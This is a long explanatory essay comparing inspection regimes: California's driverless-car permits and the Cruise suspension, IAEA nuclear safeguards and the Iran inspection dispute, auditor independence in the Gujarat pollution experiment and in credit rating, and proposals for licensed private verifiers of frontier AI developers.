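The stages resemble graduated licensing, but the required mileage is far too small to measure the risk of death. In 1987, human drivers travelled about 38 million miles for each death. A system ten times as dangerous would still have about a 97 per cent chance of completing its 100,000 test miles without killing anyone. For a truck, which must complete a million test miles, the chance would be about 77 per cent. The tests can reveal that a system handles ordinary traffic badly, but they can't establish that a system is as safe as a human driver.

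California therefore also requires a safety case, a document that covers at least 14 areas and in which the manufacturer argues from evidence that its system is safe. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that no single safety standard covers all of automated driving, so manufacturers describe the standards and methods they used. They also explain how their evidence supports the case, but don't have to submit all of the evidence. DMV staff evaluate the case, with outside technical help if they want it. Some commenters objected that the requirement went beyond industry definitions such as the one in UL 4600, UL's standard for autonomous products, but the DMV kept the requirement.

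The road test for new drivers has a pass mark, but a manufacturer seeking a deployment permit for a self-driving system has to satisfy the DMV that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define. This gives officials room to respond to technology they didn't foresee, which the Red Flag laws did not. It also makes the outcome depend heavily on the officials' judgement and on what the company tells them.

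### The Cruise suspension

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. On the night of 2 October, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to seven miles per hour. Federal prosecutors later said the car's detection system had not registered that she was there.

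Cruise met DMV and highway patrol officials the next day. In its suspension order, California DMV (2023) says that the video Cruise showed at this meeting ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked Cruise for the full video, received it on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October.

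The DMV gave two separate reasons in its order. The car's behaviour had shown that it might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and the company's omission had hindered the DMV's evaluation. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) also cites a rule against misrepresenting safety information. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but this would not delay the suspension. Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver.

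Cruise's dealings with NHTSA were similar. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, says that employees tried to show the agency a video of the dragging, but technical problems stopped that part from playing. They supplied a copy the same day, but Cruise's written report left out the dragging, and the company did not correct this in a later report. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

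California stopped the cars quickly once officials had the facts, but it depended on Cruise, the company under investigation, for the best evidence. A driver and any passengers can describe an ordinary crash, but much of what the DMV needed to know about this one was in Cruise's own recordings.

### California's rules in 2026

The new rules partly restore the traceability lost when a car has no driver. Since July 2026, police who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice to its manufacturer, which must respond within 72 hours. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local officials can order driverless cars out of an emergency area, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave.

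Manufacturers must also report system failures, hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled. The mileage figures make it possible to calculate failures and collisions per mile. The DMV dropped an older requirement to report every time a test car left autonomous mode. Those reports included routine and precautionary interventions, and the department concluded that they were of little use in assessing safety.

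The rules opened California to heavy driverless trucks for the first time. In August 2026, Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test these trucks, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

California's DMV can now restrict a fleet's size, speed, location or operation in bad weather without suspending the whole permit. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas, from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department gave as its reason that Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Three had driven into a closed section of Highway 101 on 5 November, and the next day another tried to pass police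 officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company had already paused freeway rides in May and filed a federal recall report in June describing more than a dozen similar incursions. It resumed the rides later in the year. Waymo says that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and that the Highway 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. Both claims could be true even if the cars handle roadworks badly, because an average over millions of miles can hide a rare but dangerous weakness. The DMV now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles. Until it has that proof, Waymo can carry passengers on ordinary streets and test on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

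## Nuclear inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect only where a government has agreed to inspection, and it can't close a plant or fine anyone. California could bar Waymo from its freeways because Waymo needs the state's permission to operate, but a government doesn't need anyone's permission to run a reactor.

Shoppers rely on UL to check that a lamp is safe, but those who rely most on the IAEA's inspections in Iran are its rivals, such as Israel and the United States, which may attack if they think Iran is building a bomb. A government that isn't making weapons therefore gains from letting inspectors in, because it has few other convincing ways to show this. It also takes a risk, because inspectors learn a lot about its most sensitive sites. Governments can reject individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran withdrew its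 approval of several of the agency's most experienced ones.

### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The first American proposal went much further than inspection. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity with military potential, starting with uranium mines. Earlier that year, a US government report had argued that inspection would not be enough if national governments ran the dangerous plants themselves. Baruch also proposed that no country be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

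The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was developing its own bomb, wanted the Americans to destroy theirs first and refused to give up its veto. The Security Council never adopted the plan.

President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953 offered governments the help they wanted with nuclear technology. The IAEA opened in 1957, and von Knebel's *Case Study* of its safeguards says it was originally meant to be a broker for nuclear trade and assistance. Safeguards applied to particular deals, starting in 1959 with uranium that Canada sold to Japan. The agency's 1961 rules covered only reactors below 100 megawatts. Its members extended them to larger reactors in 1965 and to fuel plants over the next three years. A country could still have one reactor under inspection and another that was not inspected at all.

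The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, closed that gap for most countries. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the states with weapons promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The treaty exempts the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Each has volunteered a list of facilities, and the agency can choose some of them to inspect. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and their agreements cover only specified items. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The nine states that have nuclear weapons are therefore inspected the least, which many other governments resent, especially as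 disarmament has not followed.

Even a state without nuclear weapons can remove nuclear material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as fueling a submarine's reactor, if it first makes an arrangement with the agency.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Under IAEA safeguards, a government first declares what nuclear material it has and how its plants are laid out, then reports every later change. Inspectors compare the plant's records with the government's reports and with what they find on site. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals, which show whether someone has opened a container but don't prevent it.

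Much of the inspection at an ordinary power station is counting, because the fuel comes in solid assemblies. The main worry is substitution. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways to hide a theft, including using dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing material from another plant for the inspection. Genuine spent fuel glows faintly blue under water, so inspectors can look for this from above the storage pool.

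The agency measures its task in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The analyst Frank Barnaby told Nature, in an article on BioEd Online, that a well-designed weapon needs only about 4 kilograms of plutonium, so the threshold may be too high.

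Inspectors also need to detect a diversion quickly. The agency estimates that a well-prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days. Plutonium still inside spent fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. The agency traditionally aimed to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium, three months for spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

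Counting doesn't work at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. The operator has to measure the plutonium in tanks, pipes and powders, and inspectors check whether the amounts balance:

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the measured stock at the beginning of a period, plus what came in, minus what went out, minus the measured stock at the end. Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 7,480, ships 7,390 and has 380 left. The MUF is 300 + 7,480 − 7,390 − 380 = 10 kilograms. This is more than a significant quantity, but it may be only a measurement error.

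### A one per cent error

Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, revisits a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT for Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Miller's figures imply that about 7,480 kilograms of plutonium would pass through the plant annually. The IAEA expects an error of about 1 per cent when a reprocessing plant closes its material balance. At Rokkasho, that error would be about 75 kilograms, or nine significant quantities.

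The smallest loss that the accounts can reliably detect is larger still:

Detectable loss = 3.29 × 0.01 × 7,480 = 246 kilograms

The 3.29 comes from two requirements. To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, the inspectors must ignore any shortfall smaller than 1.645 times the typical error, or about 123 kilograms. A real loss must exceed that level by another 123 kilograms to trigger the alarm 95 per cent of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, a theft of 8 kilograms would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 per cent to about 6.

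Counting the plutonium more often helps, because less of it passes through the plant between counts. With monthly counts, the same formula gives about 20 kilograms. That is still too high, and it leaves out the error in measuring the plutonium inside the pipes on the day of the count. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had also warned that measurement errors at large plants could hide the diversion of significant quantities.

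Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and wants much stricter controls on plutonium, but his examples are hard to dismiss. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the discrepancy had reached about 69 kilograms of plutonium by 1994. Most of it was probably powder stuck inside the equipment. Instruments could measure it only to within about 15 per cent, or 10 kilograms, so the IAEA couldn't rule out that a bomb's worth was missing. The operator resisted opening the equipment until a campaign group made the dispute public, then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment. In November 1996 it announced that the discrepancy was below 10 kilograms.

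In 2005 the operator of Britain's Thorp plant discovered that a broken pipe had been leaking for nine months, spilling liquid that contained about 190 kilograms of plutonium. The plant's accountants noticed the discrepancy before the safety staff did, but only after eight months. The plutonium had stayed inside the building, but if it had been stolen, eight months would have been plenty of time to make a bomb.

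Most discrepancies are innocent. A minister's answer in Hansard (1994) gives the yearly differences between the plutonium recorded in the books at the Sellafield site and the plutonium on hand. In five of the seven years from 1982 to 1989, the site seemed to have gained plutonium, by as much as 9.1 kilograms in one year. Theft can't explain an apparent gain, so errors of this size occur without it.

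A thief would also have to get the plutonium past cameras, seals and radiation detectors, which Miller's calculation does not include. The weakness is serious, but it mainly affects a few large plants that handle material in bulk.

### The scale and cost of inspection

The agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. According to an IAEA announcement, it carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities that year. Its regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, which member states fund through compulsory contributions based largely on national income. Safeguards took 39 per cent of the budget in 2020. If the share is similar now, they cost roughly €160 million a year, or about €50,000 per inspection, although that money also pays for laboratories, cameras and satellite images.

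### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors visited its declared reactors and fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found nothing wrong. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave the IAEA the right to go anywhere in the country, and inspectors uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment.

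Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had no routine right to enter. Their job was to check that Iraq's declared material was still there, and they found that it was. Von Knebel observes that by the standards of 1990 Iraq was in theory fully compliant. Better measurements would not have revealed the secret programme, because the accounts had never included it.

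North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in one operation in 1990. The agency's scientists could test this claim because one form of plutonium slowly decays into americium. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the plutonium was separated. The agency's samples indicated several operations, and American satellite photographs showed two sites that might hold hidden waste.

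The agency demanded access to both sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors reported North Korea to the Security Council, which urged it to comply but imposed no sanctions. In 1994 the United States negotiated a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. When the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled them. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

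### The Additional Protocol

These cases persuaded the agency's members to let it look for activities that governments had not declared. In 1997 they introduced the Additional Protocol, which a state can choose to add to its safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium and plutonium.

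With this wider access, the agency can try to conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, including any the state might have hidden. It calls this the "broader conclusion". The IAEA reports that 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force during 2024, and that 137 of them also had an Additional Protocol. It drew the broader conclusion for 75 of those 137. For 61 others, it could conclude only that the material they had declared remained in peaceful use.

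The broader conclusion doesn't depend only on a government's honesty. The EU told the agency's Board that Ukraine had again not received it for 2025 because conditions beyond the country's control prevented inspectors from verifying some of its nuclear material during Russia's invasion.

The protocol can't guarantee that inspectors will find a secret plant, and Lyman notes that the agency's head of safeguards conceded this. A centrifuge plant can fit inside an ordinary industrial building and uses little power, so inspectors usually need some idea of where to look. The protocol is also voluntary, and a government with something to hide can decline it or stop applying it, as Iran did in 2006 and again in 2021.

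### Detecting a breach and stopping it

Five states that had promised not to build nuclear weapons carried out substantial secret nuclear work, or very probably did.

| State | How the work came to light | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq | Inspections after its defeat in 1991 | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
| North Korea | IAEA samples and US satellite images, 1992 | A freeze until 2002, then a bomb test in 2006 |
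| Iran | An exile group's announcement, 2002 | Sanctions, a deal in 2015, military strikes in 2025 and 2026 |
| Libya | Western intelligence and a seized shipment, 2003 | Libya gave up its programme |
| Syria | Israeli intelligence | Israel bombed a suspected reactor in 2007 |

Ordinary IAEA inspections produced much of the first evidence only in North Korea. But none of the five is known to have obtained enough material for a bomb by secretly removing it while it was under inspection. They worked in places the agency wasn't watching, or waited until it had gone. The accounts may have deterred theft from declared stocks without preventing secret work elsewhere. The table also can't include any government that considered a secret programme and decided the risk of discovery was too high.

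The agency has very little power once it finds a breach. The Board can declare a state non-compliant, cut off the agency's technical help and refer the matter to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The NPT allows the same five states to have nuclear weapons. Baruch had wanted to abolish the veto in such cases, but the IAEA's founders left it in place.

Accurate inspections can also fail to prevent a war. On 7 March 2003 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and their own search later found no revived programme.

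### Iran since the 2025 strikes

Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran limited its uranium enrichment to 3.67 per cent uranium-235, enough for a power station. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching to 60 per cent. Weapons typically use about 90 per cent. In 2025 the IAEA said it could not give an assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful until Iran helped resolve the agency's outstanding questions.

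On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The finding did not prevent the war, but it probably didn't cause it either, since Israel had prepared its attack long before the vote.

The agency estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). If all of it was at 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Nobody outside Iran has verified what happened to the uranium.

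In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) told its Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but Iran kept them away from the bombed ones. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear sites. In June the United States and Iran signed an interim peace accord. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the accord required inspections, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to let inspectors in.

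In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the step as largely symbolic, since China and Russia can veto sanctions. In November Grossi told the Board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). At the end of the month the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation again rejected demands for inspection and wanted the agency to condemn the strikes (Deccan Chronicle, *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes*, 2026).

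Iran argues that routine inspection is "materially impracticable" under continuous attack, according to its state broadcaster (Press TV, *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression*, 2026). Britain, France, Germany and the United States answer that no technical obstacle remains, and the IAEA (2025) maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

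The agency seems to be right about the law. But whether or not Iran wants a bomb, it has an understandable reason to keep the uranium's location secret, because a report to the inspectors might help someone target it. Safeguards depend on a government believing that openness will make it safer, and two rounds of bombing have given Iran good reason to doubt this.

The loss will be hard to repair, and some of the uncertainty about the uranium may be permanent. Inspectors rely on an unbroken record from seals, cameras and earlier measurements, and that record now has a gap of about a year and a half. Grossi said that inspectors would first check whether the seals were intact and whether anything was missing. If uranium has moved, they will have to measure it again and work out whether the total is plausible, given that an unknown amount was lost in the bombing.

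Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, points out that hardly anyone doubted the agency's main findings about Iran, and Iran was bombed anyway. Brundage favours an equivalent agency for AI, but concludes that agreeing on the facts doesn't settle what to do about them. Inspectors can measure enriched uranium, but it is harder to establish whether a government has decided to turn it into a weapon, and Israel and the United States apparently disagreed about whether Iran had.

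### Advice on reactor safety

National regulators, rather than the IAEA, regulate the safety of nuclear power stations. The agency writes safety standards, which governments can adopt or ignore, and sends teams of experts to review a plant or a regulator when a government invites them. Compensation for accidents falls under separate treaties, national laws and liability insurance.

An IAEA review team visited Japan in 2007 and recommended that the government clarify how its two nuclear safety bodies divided their work. The agency could not enforce the recommendation, and Japan still had both bodies when the reactors at Fukushima melted down in 2011. Clearer roles might not have prevented the accident, which began with an earthquake and a tsunami much higher than the plant's defences.

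Brundage credits the IAEA with helping to avoid another accident on the scale of Chernobyl. This is a little generous, because Fukushima received the same top rating on the international accident scale, although it released much less radioactive material. Reactor design and national regulation also contributed a lot to the safety record.

The agency's safety work has grown more urgent in wartime. On 17 May 2026 a drone strike damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates, and the station then needed backup diesel generators, Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2026). The agency can send experts and warn the world about such dangers, but it can't defend a plant from attack.

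### Did safeguards limit the spread of weapons?

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Safeguards may not explain the difference, because Kennedy's figure was a guess and many of the countries he had in mind might never have built a bomb even without them. The first comprehensive safeguards agreement, with Finland, took effect only in 1972.

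The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reported in 2016 that countries that had ratified the NPT were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Countries with no interest in a bomb are the most willing to sign, but Fuhrmann and Lupu adjusted for this and still found an effect. Their result is fairly good evidence that the treaty matters. It is weaker evidence that inspection does, because nearly every state that joins promises not to build nuclear weapons and accepts inspectors at the same time.

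Other researchers have found effects from alliances and sanctions. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber reported in 2014 that countries with a security guarantee from a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to seek their own weapons. Nicholas Miller argued the same year that people underrate sanctions because they look mainly at the countries that defied them. The threat of sanctions often deters countries that depend on American trade or aid, so people who study only imposed sanctions miss these successes.

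South Korea shows why it is hard to separate these causes. In the early 1970s it had a secret weapons programme and was negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened the two countries' alliance and the financing of South Korea's reactors. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and dropped the French plant the next year. A statistical study would count it as a country that joined the treaty and built no bomb, but American pressure seems to have been the main cause.

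The technology half of the bargain may even have helped some weapons programmes. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reported in 2014 that countries receiving more IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. Governments that already wanted a bomb may have asked for more help, so the finding doesn't show that the help led countries to pursue weapons.

The IAEA describes the deterrent effect of safeguards as essentially impossible to quantify. Alliances and the threat of sanctions have probably done more than safeguards to change governments' minds about building nuclear weapons, but safeguards have made the threat of sanctions more credible by raising the chance of catching a government that cheats. Safeguards are also useful to a government that has already decided to give up its weapons. South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in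 1991. It then opened its records and former weapons sites to IAEA inspectors, who compared decades of production figures with the uranium on hand and found no sign that any was missing.

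## Who chooses and pays the inspector

An inspector can be independent in one way and dependent in another. A district judge appointed the steamboat inspectors of 1838, but their fees came from the owners whose boats they inspected. Assessing independence therefore takes four separate questions: who selects the inspector, who pays, who controls access to the evidence, and who loses if the inspector is wrong. The answers differ across the four historical bodies.

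| Body | Who selects? | Who pays? | Who controls access? | What does the body lose by a mistake? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hartford | The owner picks the insurer, which sends its own inspector | The owner, through the premium | The owner, who must stop the boiler for a full examination | The claim, up to the policy limit |
| UL | The manufacturer picks the laboratory | The manufacturer (at first, insurers) | The manufacturer supplies samples, but UL visits factories unannounced | Reputation, and perhaps customers |
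| DMV | The state | The state, partly from applicants' fees | The state in a driving test; the company for most driverless-car data | Very little money |
| IAEA | The agency, though a government can reject individual inspectors | Member states, through compulsory contributions | The inspected government | Reputation |

None of these bodies is independent in every column. Hartford lost money when it made mistakes, but an unhappy owcould switch insurers. The IAEA's funding doesn't depend on what it reports, but Iran can keep the agency's inspectors out. It is hard to tell from history which of the four questions matters most, because these bodies differ in so many other ways. An experiment on pollution audits in India gives better evidence.

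### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to submit a yearly pollution audit. Each factory chooses and pays a certified audit firm. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report that auditors and factories told them an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Taking the measurements properly at a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors evidently weren't taking them.

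The economists and the state's pollution regulator ran an experiment with 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for new rules in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new rules, each factory had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, nearly twice what the other factories reported paying. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

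Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of the factories that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93 per cent of the factories were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings, 73 per cent, fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19 per cent of the colleges' readings.

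Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the factories falsely reported compliance in about 29 per cent of readings. The new rules cut this by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories that hadn't chosen them. The improvement therefore can't simply be due to more honest firms volunteering for the experiment.

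The factories under the new rules also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other factories about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came mainly from the dirtiest factories. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for serious violations. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten.

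The evidence on emissions is weaker than the evidence on reporting. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference in emissions. When the economists capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations and was of borderline statistical significance, though they had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

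The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so its results don't separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of higher pay and repeat readings. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But Duflo and colleagues think the parts work best together. If a factory can still replace its auditor, for example, the auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency, even when someone occasionally repeats the readings.

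Gujarat's old system had rules against dishonest auditors. The regulator could strike them off, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. These rules achieved little because hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. The threat of losing a licence is weak if the licensing body has no independent way to discover a bad audit.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors used to buy the ratings, but around 1970 the agencies began charging the companies that issued the debt. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that bundled home loans into securities could approach several agencies and hire the one that promised the best rating. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 later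 lost that rating.

The payment arrangement wasn't the only cause. The agencies' models also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once, and an honest analyst could have made that mistake. Two studies from 2011, which Duflo and colleagues cite, give more direct evidence of bias. John Griffin and Dragon Tang studied one agency's ratings of complex debt securities and found that the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with the business side, and that the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, with one agency paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

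The rating agencies had a reason to protect their reputations, as their defenders had argued, since a rating that nobody believes is worthless. But that incentive didn't prevent the failure. An agency earns its fee immediately, while the damage to its reputation may come years later or fall on all the agencies together.

Governments have been slow to change who hires and pays private inspectors. After a series of accounting scandals, the US Congress created an oversight board for company auditors in 2002. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

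### Hydrolevel and the boiler code

A standards body can also be unfairly strict with one firm. By the 1980s, 46 states had adopted ASME's boiler code. The code required heating boilers to have a device that cut off the fuel when the water dropped to the lowest visible point of the gauge glass. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In 1971 it lost an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, to a small company, Hydrolevel. Hydrolevel's device cut off the fuel after a short delay, which kept bubbles and surges in the water from shutting the boiler down unnecessarily.

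According to Hoke (2011), in *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior*, McDonnell & Miller vice president John James was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. Its chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive vice president of Hartford Steam Boiler. The two men then met with other McDonnell & Miller officials and helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay satisfied the code. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it. ASME passed the letter to Hardin for an answer, unaware that he had helped write it.

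Hardin wrote that a delay gave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay at a safe level. ASME sent his answer on its letterhead, signed by a staff member, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to suggest that Hydrolevel's device violated the code. When Hydrolevel complained, ASME clarified that a delay was acceptable if the device still cut off the fuel in time, but many customers remained wary. Hydrolevel sued after James revealed his part in the letter at a Senate hearing, but it was bankrupt before the trial.

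McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hartford for $75,000. ASME refused to settle, arguing that it shouldn't be responsible for what its volunteers did without permission. It lost, and the judgment came to $4.5 million. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court majority reasoned that if ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have an incentive to supervise its volunteers as little as possible. The decision changed the answer to the fourth question for standards bodies. According to Hoke, ASME and others then changed their committee procedures significantly.

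Hartford's stake in preventing explosions did not stop one of its executives from misusing the code. An insurer that approves a dangerous device may have to pay for an explosion, but it loses almost nothing by keeping a safe device off the market. Hartford's owner also bought McDonnell & Miller soon afterwards, which gave the two firms a common interest. One lawsuit can't show how common such abuse is, but it shows that putting an insurer on the committee doesn't always prevent it.

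### The case for licensed private verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set safety outcomes and license private regulators, and AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, calls a similar scheme "private governance" and compares it to the supervision of banks. The non-profit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. The private bodies in these plans are usually called independent verification organizations (IVOs).

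Hadfield and Ball both start from the premise that legislators and officials understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that any tests they wrote into law would soon be out of date. An IVO could change its methods in weeks, and several competing IVOs might find better tests than one agency would. Daniel King, also of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the leading federal bill because it would license IVOs instead of putting detailed technical standards into law. These writers want to avoid rules like Britain's Red Flag laws, which were written with steam engines in mind.

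That bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Democrat Lori Trahan among its sponsors. It would require the largest developers to hire a licensed IVO. The requirement would apply to companies that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The IVO would judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophe were adequate, including for models that only the company's own staff use. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk.

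The July bill answers the four questions as follows:

- **Selection.** The developer chooses among the licensed IVOs.
- **Payment.** The developer hires the IVO, under conflict-of-interest rules that the Commerce Department would write.
- **Access.** The developer must provide unredacted records, staff and systems on request, and the IVO must report any significant limits on what it could see.
- **Loss.** The department must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

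The IVO would report at least every six months and send its report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it before officials saw it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry thought the auditing in an earlier draft went too far. IAPP's *A View from DC* reports that the same draft, from June, would also have given IVOs a liability shield. A shield makes it easier to start a verification business but removes one of the few ways a careless verifier could lose money.

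LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The July text would have overridden state laws that imposed new auditing duties on AI developers, according to BillTrack50. Trahan has since revised it, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the new version would leave stronger state laws in place.

State legislatures have tried different versions. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. It failed in this year's session. Connecticut passed a broad AI law this spring that includes a multi-year pilot. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and their certification will help a company in court without giving it complete protection. Virginia has told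 a state commission to study the idea.

### Weil's objection and the replies

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objected in AI Frontiers in July 2026 that developers would usually choose and pay their own IVOs under these plans. An IVO that wanted repeat business would have a reason to be lenient, and a developer could look for the most lenient one. Competition, which Hadfield and Ball expect to improve verification, would then make it worse. Weil thinks a liability shield adds to the problem, because a developer would choose the precautions that earned the shield, even if others would reduce the risk more.

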